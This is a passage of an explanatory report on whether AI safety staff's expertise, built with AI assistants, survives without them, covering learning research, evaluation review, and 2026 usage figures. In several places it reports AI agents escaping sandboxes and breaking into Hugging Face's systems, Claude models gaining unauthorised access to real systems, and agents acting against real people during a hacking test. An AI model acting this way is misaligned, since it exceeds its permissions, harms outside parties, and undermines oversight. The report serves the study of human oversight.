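# Does AI safety expertise built with AI help hold up without it?

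## What does it mean for expertise to depend on AI, and how could one tell?

AI safety is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to judge whether they do. People in the field now learn and do much of their work with AI systems that write code, run experiments and explain results. A researcher who works this way for a year may well produce a great deal, but it is less clear what they could do if the AI were unavailable or its honesty were in doubt.

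No one appears to have published an experiment that took AI away from safety staff and measured what they could still do. The evidence comes from studies of students, programmers, doctors and pilots, so it applies only indirectly to safety work. To use it, readers need to know what each study measured, and explaining that requires a few terms.

### The people and the work

A *safety practitioner* is someone whose job is to make AI systems safe or to judge whether they are. The term covers alignment researchers (who try to give AI systems the aims their developers intend), evaluators, red-teamers (who attack a system to find its weak points), auditors and technical regulators. Much of their work concerns evaluations, which are sets of tasks for an AI model with a rule for scoring its attempts. The scores inform decisions about releasing the model.

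Evaluations are software, so someone has to debug them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of evaluations going wrong. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Other agents scored too high because they found the answers in online blogs or copied a fix from a project's version history.

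Practitioners also read transcripts, which record the instruction for each attempt, the agent's messages and tool calls, and what the tools returned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have mistaken those failures for a lack of ability.

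Then someone must judge whether a result supports a safety claim. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a chain of inferences from the score to a capability, then to usefulness outside the test, and then to safe deployment. Any of these inferences can be wrong. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same failing mark as one that deletes a whole branch of a code repository. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same mark as one that never considered it.

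Planning an experiment is a different sort of task, which includes deciding how much evidence is enough. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that a person must read about 75 transcripts, and find nothing wrong in any, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. They assume that the reader notices 80% of flaws. If 5% of transcripts are flawed, that reader has a 4% chance of finding a flaw in each transcript, and the probability of finding none in 75 is 0.96^75, a little under 5%. A less skilled reader, who notices fewer flaws, has to read more transcripts.

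Practitioners also check automated graders, which are language models that mark other models' answers. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* programme includes a statistical method for doing this.

*AI assistance* means help from an AI system with the substance of tasks like these. *Unassisted performance* is how well a person does them with no AI help, but the term is unclear unless one also specifies which other resources the person may use. For example, Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that search transcripts for flaws. The human reviewers who labelled the first batch of transcripts worked without the scanners, but they could search the web and consult a language model.

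People also lose little by being unable to do some tasks without AI, such as checking evaluation transcripts. A single evaluation task can produce between 100 million and a billion tokens (fragments of words) of transcript, far more than anyone can read, and Mohl and colleagues report that some of the flaws their scanners found were difficult or impossible for the human reviewers to find without help. The harder cases are the jobs that remain with a person, such as deciding what a scanner should look for and whether to believe what it reports.

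### Doing well with help, and learning something

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments showing that how well people do during practice is an unreliable guide to what they have learned. It defines *performance* as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and *learning* as relatively permanent changes that support later use. In a 1929 experiment, people who kept studying a word list after they could recite all of it remembered more of it, up to 28 days later, than people who had stopped at that point, so they were still learning even though their recitation could not improve. In a 1969 experiment, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest did worse during training than a rested group but caught up after a delay, so their worse performance did not mean they had learned less.

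Those studies of memory and movement establish that the gap exists, but not how large it is when the help comes from an AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants played a game scored in discs, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores while people had it, but in later rounds without it they had no reliable advantage over people who had played unaided throughout. Across 97 participants, assisted and unassisted scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.307, accounting for roughly 9% of the variation). People who scored higher with the assistant tended to score slightly lower without it, which is the opposite of what a manager would need to pick out skilled staff by their assisted work. People's own impressions were no better as a guide. After the unassisted round, the group that had practised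 with AI rated its success higher than the comparison group did.

Lasting learning involves both retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define *retention* as maintaining knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and *transfer* as the ability to apply them to a range of situations beyond the one in which a person learned them. An evaluator who learned in November how answers leak into a test environment, and can still find such a leak in March, has retained the skill. If the March leak is in an unfamiliar evaluation, the evaluator has also transferred the skill.

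Transfer can be near or far. In the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), near transfer goes from one school task to a highly similar one, and far transfer goes from school subjects to settings outside school. For a safety practitioner, near transfer might be spotting leaked answers in one coding benchmark after practising on another. Far transfer might be reading a company's safety report and noticing that a model could pass the main test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. Far transfer probably matters more for oversight (human checking of AI systems, with the ability to find errors and intervene), because new models fail in new ways. It is also much harder to define. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that a century of dispute over whether far transfer occurs remained unresolved because researchers were using one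 name for different things. It lists nine dimensions along which a new situation can differ from the old one, including the subject, the physical setting and the time elapsed. A claim that people trained with AI "do not transfer" their skill is incomplete unless it specifies how the new situation differs along these dimensions.

*Cognitive offloading* is the most obvious reason why AI help might crowd out learning. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so as to reduce mental effort, as when someone tilts their head to read a rotated image or sets a phone reminder. Asking an AI system why an experiment failed is also offloading, though it replaces reasoning rather than memory. Whether this does any harm later depends on what the person hands over. Forgetting the syntax of a plotting library matters little,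 but a practitioner who no longer guesses at the cause of a strange result before asking the AI may be skipping the exercise that builds judgement.

### Skill never acquired, skill lost, skill kept

Writers on medical training were the first to name the possible outcomes. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) uses "never-skilling" for a learner's failure to develop basic competence because AI did too much of the reasoning during training. This is called *failure to acquire* below. *Deskilling* is an experienced clinician's loss of existing competence. A person could also keep the skill, or even improve it, while using AI every day.

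A learner can also absorb the AI's errors and repeat them when working without it, which Quinn and others call mis-skilling. For example, a safety evaluator might pick up a wrong rule from an assistant about when a result is statistically meaningful. The evaluator may still feel and look competent.

Testing people before and after they use AI can show that they have lost a skill, but it will miss a skill they never acquired. Detecting that gap requires comparing them with people who trained differently or with a fixed standard. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The resident may once have been able to reason through such a case, or may never have done it. Proposed "comprehension audits", oral examinations in which researchers explain their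 work without AI-generated answers, are meant to detect the same difficulty in explaining one's work.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician can be close to a novice when faced with a particular kind of case. The same is surely true of safety practitioners. Someone who has worked on the internals of neural networks for ten years and builds their first hacking evaluation with AI help risks failing to learn one skill while possibly losing another.

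### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. But operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more than average skill. Monitoring is also hard, since the operator must judge the work of a system that the owners installed because it does that work better than the operator.

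Bainbridge also described failure to acquire, without using the term. People learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was right, and they understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had mostly been manual operators. Bainbridge reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would not have. Safety teams are in a similar position when the senior people learned to debug evaluations by hand and the junior people learned with an assistant.

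The parallel is limited because a plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act, whereas someone reviewing an evaluation usually has days and can look things up. The argument about sudden take-over therefore applies less well than the one about monitoring. Bainbridge also argues from studies of memory, vigilance and control, and does not measure how much skill any group of operators lost. The remedies Bainbridge proposes are modest, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or simulator practice where that is impossible. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

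*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) restates that irony as a mathematical model of a firm, a worker and an AI system that sometimes fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less often and the worker uses it less often. In the main version of the model, learning also requires an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, because the worker has little to learn from one that never works and gets little practice with one that never fails. The model assumes these relationships, and it also assumes that workers whose skill is at or above the AI's level keep it whatever they do, so it can't show whether the best experts lose theirs.

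### Two quantities

Testing an argument like Bainbridge's requires deciding which difference in performance to measure. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes two such differences. The paper presents a protocol for studying fact-checking, in which people judge whether claims are true with or without an AI tool, and includes only a short illustration from real data. Both measures are general enough to use elsewhere.

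The *transfer effect* (Trattner's "Epistemic Transfer Effect", or ETE) compares people who practised in different ways, at a later date, when none of them has the AI:

ETE(c, k) = average of [ Y_later(c) − Y_later(k) ]

Here c is the practice under study, such as practice with AI, and k is the practice it is compared with. Y_later(c) is the score a person would get on the later test after practice c. The same person can't be observed under both c and k, so an experimenter assigns people to them at random and compares the group averages. The later test must use new items, because old ones may only measure memory of the answers. It must also come after a delay. Trattner gives one to two weeks as an example and suggests longer follow-ups for professional use. People taking the test must not use the original AI tool or an equivalent one, and the experimenter must specify what else they may consult.

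The *tool-removal cost* (TRC) holds the practice fixed and varies only whether the person has the tool at that moment:

TRC(c) = average of [ Y_now(c, with tool) − Y_now(c, without tool) ]

In Trattner's protocol, this test comes immediately after practice, and each person gets the tool on a random selection of items. Trattner reports a study of health claims that randomly assigned 552 American adults to three kinds of practice. Two groups used different versions of an AI whose answers were always correct, and the third practised with sources instead. In the test after practice, both AI groups had the AI for the first four claims but not for the last four. One of these groups got 88.6% right with it and 69.2% without, a gap of 19.4 percentage points. Trattner declines to call that gap a removal cost, because fatigue, practice or habits formed on the first four claims could have affected the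 scores on the last four.

A transfer effect is relative to k, so the choice of k can change the conclusion. Comparing with people who practised the same task unaided shows what people gave up by practising with AI. Comparing with people who did something unrelated shows whether practising with AI was better than not practising. A study needs both comparisons to answer both questions. Trattner cites an experiment that made the first comparison, in which programmers with AI access mastered an unfamiliar software library less well than programmers who learned it without AI.

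The removal cost, the drop in performance when the tool is taken away, depends on the quality of the tool as much as on the person, so a large drop does not by itself show dependence or damage. A better tool raises people's removal cost even if their own ability has not changed, and somebody with no training at all may have the largest removal cost of anyone. Trattner keeps the word "cost" for continuity but warns that the quantity measures the current advantage of having the tool, not loss of skill or psychological dependence.

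Trattner reads the removal cost and the transfer effect together. If the tool helps now and later unassisted performance is equivalent to the comparison group's, the profile is "verification on loan", meaning that the extra accuracy is lost when the tool is removed. If the tool helps now but later performance is worse than the comparison group's, there is a transfer penalty alongside the current benefit. A positive transfer effect is a gain relative to the comparison group, whatever the removal cost. The removal cost can also be negative, when a bad tool lowers people's accuracy, and this is compatible with any transfer effect. In Trattner's hypothetical example, the removal cost is 20 points, and later accuracy is 70% after AI practice, 70% after unaided practice and 60% after no practice. The same tool therefore counts as verification on loan when compared with unaided practice, and as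 a 10-point gain when compared with no practice.

A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown equivalence, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim equivalence, Trattner requires researchers to set in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. In the health-claims study, the delayed comparison between two versions of the AI interface showed neither a clear difference nor equivalence. Trattner leaves such cases unresolved, and adds that nobody has yet validated the profile labels as predictors of anything.

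### An invented example: planted flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety organisation wants to know whether its reviewers learn to find flaws in evaluation code. Its staff plant four types of flaw that Mohl and colleagues looked for in real benchmarks: answers the model can access, broken tools, tasks a model can solve by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. (This is feasible, since Mohl and colleagues altered tasks in this way to develop their scanners.) The staff randomly assign the reviewers to three groups. One practises with an AI assistant, one practises unaided, and one does unrelated work. Two weeks later, everyone reviews new code with ordinary documentation but no AI, except that the group that practised with AI gets its assistant back for a random half of the code. Trattner would measure the drop in performance when AI is removed straight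 after practice, but this example measures it in the later session to keep to one set of figures.

| Practice | Flaws found later, without AI | Flaws found later, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 55% | 80% |
| Unaided | 65% | not measured |
| None | 50% | not measured |

The three results are

transfer effect against unaided practice: 55 − 65 = −10 percentage points

transfer effect against no practice: 55 − 50 = +5 percentage points

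tool-removal cost after AI practice: 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points

The −10 means that reviewers who practised with the assistant did worse than those who practised on their own, and the +5 means that they still did somewhat better than those who had no practice. A head of training who reads only the −10 will want to restrict the assistant, while one who reads only the +5 will want to hand it out more widely. The −10 is the relevant figure if junior reviewers would otherwise do the reviews by hand, and the +5 is relevant if the organisation would never have given them reviews to do without AI. If the assistant lets a reviewer finish three evaluations in the time one used to take, the experimenter must also decide whether to give the groups equal hours or equal numbers of reviews, and the result may depend on that choice.

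This difference affects how much a reviewer must read. If the same detection rates held for transcripts, then by the earlier calculation, a reviewer who catches 65% of flaws would need to read about 91 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. One who catches 55% would need about 108, and a reviewer who doesn't know their detection rate is only 55% would stop too early.

The three figures don't show whether anyone lost a skill, because the example has no test from before the practice. If all the groups had started at 50%, the AI-practised reviewers improved by 5 points and nobody declined. If they had all started at 60% on code of the same difficulty, the AI-practised reviewers fell by 5 points, the idle group fell by 10, and only the unaided group improved. The transfer effects are −10 and +5 in both cases. Only the second case would be deskilling, and even then AI practice reduced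 the decline compared with doing nothing.

Removal cost depends on the assistant's quality as well as the reviewers' skill, so the 25 points are easy to over-interpret. If the developer improves the assistant so that the same reviewers find 95% of flaws with it, their removal cost rises to 40 points while their unassisted score stays at 55%. If the untrained group could also reach 80% with the assistant, its removal cost would be 30 points, higher than that of the people who practised. The 80% is also a joint score for the reviewer and the assistant. If the assistant found 82% by itself, the reviewer would add nothing to the count, and anyone relying on that reviewer for oversight would want to know. Neither of Trattner's quantities includes a test of the AI alone, so an organisation has to run one separately.

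The table leaves out numbers that determine how firm the conclusions are. If each group had 40 reviewers, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points around the group average, the margin of error on a difference between groups would be about 9 points either way. The −10 would then be just large enough to distinguish from zero, but the +5 would not. Variation among the flaws would widen the margin further, so a serious test needs many flaws as well as many reviewers.

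For many safety judgements, nobody knows the right answer, a problem that fact-checkers have to a lesser degree. A planted flaw supplies a right answer, but people can only plant kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of. Bainbridge described the same difficulty with industrial simulators. No one can simulate an unknown fault, so operators have to practise general strategies on the faults their trainers know.

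## How much of AI safety work is now done with AI?

Staff at the largest AI companies now use AI to write most of their code, and their safety teams probably do too. It is harder to establish how much of the rest of safety work involves AI, because the published figures cover whole companies or research departments, and only a few details concern safety teams. The companies also compiled most of the figures themselves, about products they sell.

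### Anthropic's study of its staff

The most detailed account is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), from the company that develops the Claude models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, the staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half used it daily for debugging, and 42% used it daily to explain existing code.

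Most of this use was supervised. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept design decisions for themselves. But between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21.

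Some interviewees worried about what they no longer learned incidentally. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads unrelated documentation and code, and learns how the system works by doing so. One interviewee said there was "a lot less of that going on" because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and lacked the expertise as a result. Incidental learning probably matters a good deal in safety work. For example, an evaluator searching a test environment for one bug may find a leaked answer that nobody had thought to ask about.

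Other staff were unconcerned. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". A third said they had lost skill as a software engineer but expected to regain it if needed. Nobody tested either the optimistic or the pessimistic beliefs.

Employees had also begun asking Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said that teamwork had not changed, but others reported fewer chances for mentoring. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. However, a senior colleague who answers a question also finds out what the person asking has misunderstood, and a team loses that information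 when the question goes to Claude. Another senior engineer, who had learned to program "the hard way", thought that someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

Anthropic also sorted the study's August transcripts by team and by main coding task. Its Alignment & Safety team used Claude Code for front-end development (building what a user sees on screen) in 7.5% of cases, the highest share of any team, often to visualise data. A researcher who can't build a web page unaided has probably lost little that oversight requires, but somebody on the team has to understand what a chart leaves out, because the way it groups and averages results affects which failures anyone notices. The task categories in the other 92.5% can be broad. Debugging, for example, includes both fixing a chart and fixing an evaluation. The percentages are also shares of the team's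 Claude use, so they don't measure how much work the team did without it.

Anthropic recruited 68 of the respondents through posts in internal channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. It then interviewed the first 53 to respond, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and respondents compared their work with the previous year from memory. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. These weaknesses affect the productivity figures more than the accounts of lost learning, since employees had little reason to invent a drawback in their employer's product. But the accounts come from a handful of people, so they can't establish how common the experience was.

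### The 2026 figures

The models that Anthropic's staff used in August 2025 are now well out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* updates the coding figures to May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a later Anthropic measure, which uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research organisation. The figures are hard to compare because each measures something different.

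| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4 times | Output with Claude compared with having no AI, as estimated by the median of 130 Anthropic research staff | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's research and development work that Claude "leads" | Bodkin and colleagues |
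| August 2026 | Over 90% | The same work, counting everything in which AI at least "collaborates" | Bodkin and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 | Workdays of agent running time per workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation | OpenAI |

The 80% and 26% figures are compatible, because Claude can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed and interpreted. The 26% is more relevant to expertise. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work.

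The estimate of fourfold output is the weakest of these numbers. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful (Mythos Preview was the Claude model in question). It offers a rough guess that making staff work about five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress, and it treats a real fourfold gain as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The exact multiple matters less for dependence than staff's belief in it, because people who think they would lose three quarters of their output without AI are unlikely to work without it for practice.

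Total agent running time at OpenAI was below total human labour before June 2026 and more than three times as high by mid-August. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), a news report in Fortune, presents this ratio as agents doing three days' work for every one by human researchers. But running time doesn't measure work done, since an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The count also covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures do show how fast habits changed. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

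People were still directing the work. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Interventions are weak evidence of understanding, though, because a researcher may step in after spotting a flaw in the method or just because the program crashed.

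OpenAI's records also suggest that researchers are asking colleagues fewer questions. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. This is better evidence than Anthropic's interviews that people ask each other less, because it comes from behaviour. It doesn't show that they learn less, since an agent's explanation might be as good as a colleague's.

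Anthropic staff corrected Claude or took over from it at a steadily falling rate over the year to mid-2026, even on the most open-ended tasks. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude writes code that works, which surely explains a large part of the fall. But corrections would also become rarer if people checked less carefully or lost the skill to notice errors. Planting known errors, as in the earlier invented example, would help distinguish these explanations.

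The clearest 2026 example of AI doing safety research is an experiment that Anthropic published in April. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Researchers then measure how much of the gap a method recovers:

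gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in around a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The comparison favours the agents, because two people working ordinary hours for a week have only about 80 hours between them. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents did most of the work that a junior safety researcher would normally learn from, so the concern that Bainbridge reported about the next generation of plant operators applies here too.

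### Who still reads the code?

Heavy use of AI need not weaken a person's grasp of the work if they read what it produces, but some researchers say they have largely stopped doing so. Selsam (2026), who had worked on AI for more than fifteen years, almost five of them at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. The statement drew press coverage in mid-September 2026. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam also described researchers and engineers as increasingly dependent on the models "even to perceive the world", and reported barely looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another produced, and that people were still reading the code about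 one model generation earlier.

This testimony comes from people in a good position to know, but only two of them. Selsam works on training methods, not safety, and was arguing more broadly that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to the same statement, AI has sped up coding dramatically, but designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments remains a bottleneck.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in public records of 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, each of which is a proposed change to a project's code that other people can review before it is added. They counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks,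 and they excluded reviews by bots.

By that measure, human review held up well for ordinary contributors. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, slightly more than in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when repositories with more regular contributors were given more weight. The exception was 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. The study did not establish how much of that bulk output came from AI.

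Comments fell much further. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines of code reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote roughly 1.8 on changes with no trace of AI (down 54%) and 1.4 on changes with such traces (down 64%). The decline was similar in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, so newer, less careful projects joining the sample do not explain it.

Part of the explanation is that contributors now submit much more code. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At the comment rates above, and if people reviewed all of it, that contributor's code would have drawn about 25 comments in early 2024 and between 25 and 32 in 2026. This calculation is rough because it applies average comment rates to a median contributor. So reviewers may be commenting about as much as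 before, on nearly three times as much code. If so, their effort has held roughly steady but hasn't kept up with the amount of code, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on review to catch a rare and serious flaw.

None of these figures measures understanding. A reviewer may understand a change and have no comments, or not understand it and still comment on a variable name. Comments per changed line would also fall if AI fixed trivial faults before a person saw them, or if it added long routine passages that need no comment, because the line count includes every changed line, even in files generated by software. Review comments come from other people, so they don't show whether the person who submitted the change could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that comprehension could be poor when the figures are stable, or good when they fall. They offer the data as a guide to where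 to look more closely, and propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly.

There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying the data to safety teams. First, the study found traces of AI in only 17% of changes by mid-2026, which it treats as a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Its "non-AI" group therefore includes a good deal of AI-written code, which may be why comments fell in both groups. Second, open-source projects differ from the private codebases of AI companies. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. These reviews improve safety, but they also give people a reason to read less of the code themselves.

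Much safety research is done by small teams that write code for a single experiment, and a survey of scientists may be a closer comparison for them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each account described one task, how the researcher used AI for it and how they checked the result. The main uses were data handling, visualisation, debugging, mathematical computing and statistical analysis, all of which are also routine in evaluation work. More than half of the accounts mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person.

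Running code shows whether it crashes, but usually not whether a scoring rule gives credit for an unfinished answer or the analysis dropped the failed attempts. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not associated with the checks they reported. It was associated instead with how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Inexperienced and experienced programmers reported similar checks, but the inexperienced ones trusted the AI more than themselves, while the experienced ones trusted themselves more. This is worrying for people entering AI safety, because a newcomer who defers to the AI has little reason to work through a result that looks wrong. The accounts date from 2025 and rely on people's memories of what they did, so the current pattern among safety researchers could be better or worse.

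### Heavy use, preference and inability

Nearly all of this evidence is about heavy use of AI, and we can't infer from it whether people could still do the same work by hand. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, had not written any code for about five months. That person might still program well but have more useful work to do, or might now struggle with a task that was once easy.

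Some people simply prefer to work with AI. METR reported in 2026 that some developers were unwilling to do tasks without it, though they may have been able to. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. If people keep the tasks on which they would miss AI most out of an experiment that takes it away, the experiment will tend to underestimate how much they depend on it.

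People who prefer working with AI for long enough can lose the ability to work without it, and a few of Anthropic's engineers acted on that worry. One occasionally worked without Claude on a problem it could certainly have solved, to stay sharp. Another worried less about coding unaided than about supervising Claude safely, which may require the skills that relying on Claude erodes.

There is little evidence of people being unable to do work without AI, and the clearest case isn't deskilling, because the person never had the skill. A backend engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study built a complex user interface by instructing Claude, and said afterwards, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." This counts as a failure to acquire the skill only if the engineer would otherwise have learned to build interfaces rather than left the job to a specialist. Safety teams must have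 many such cases, because AI lets a person who knows one part of the field produce work in another.

The engineer's remark also conflates being unable to do something with being unable to do it in time. The latter can be enough to make an organisation dependent on AI. Staff at Anthropic estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and by the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Even if those engineers kept all their skills, they could not write and read that much code by hand.

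## When would safety staff have to work without AI, and does it matter if they cannot?

Being unable to work without AI is a problem only for safety staff who sometimes have to. They will probably rarely be without any AI. More often, they would lose their best assistant, or have reason to distrust it, and still have a weaker one to use.

### Losing the assistant, or having to distrust it

The simplest case is an outage in the middle of an incident. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. If the same fault had taken Claude offline, the engineers would have had to do that slower work themselves. The estimate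 also presumably assumes engineers who still debug such faults regularly.

Investigators can also lose access to one particular model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that its staff investigated with GLM 5.2, an open-source model that an organisation can run on its own machines, where no provider can withdraw it. But METR, which investigated at OpenAI with Redwood Research, reported that it could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, or more than 200 a day.

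A harder case is when the assistant is itself under suspicion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, being tested without their usual safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's staff do much of their work with Claude, so the assistant they would normally use to investigate was closely related to the models under investigation. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR as well as its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from misaligned Claude models (ones with aims their developers did not intend), is similarly circular because it includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may well find mistakes, but it isn't independent. Even an honest model may overlook the same things as the system it examines if they share training.

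Security rules can also prevent staff from using AI assistants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter controls on internet access. Those controls apply to the agents under test, not to the assistants that staff use. But if a site cut every outside connection, staff could not use assistants hosted elsewhere and would have only the AI that the site's own machines could run.

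Finally, a regulator may want answers from a person. The questions could resemble those asked in reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They asked what counted as severe harm, whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and what would make the argument expire. Someone who had AI assemble a safety case might struggle to answer such questions in person, even with notes. Barrett and colleagues warn that having a safety case does not ensure that the key people understand the risks, and they advise reviewers to look for evidence of that understanding.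 An interview like this may be the most likely situation in which staff have no AI at all, and it requires them to explain rather than code.

Having no AI is very different from having an older or independent model. In the invented example of planted flaws, reviewers found 80% of flaws with their assistant and 55% without it, so losing all AI would lower their detection rate by 25 percentage points. If an older model brought them up to 70%, the drop would be only 10 points. But an older model can be much worse at difficult work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months, so a team that fell back on a six-month-old model might have had one that succeeded about a quarter of the time. This comparison is rough because another Claude model judged success and the mix of tasks changed. An older model from the same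 developer is also a poor choice if the worry is shared blind spots, since it probably learned from much the same data.

### The skills that supervision uses

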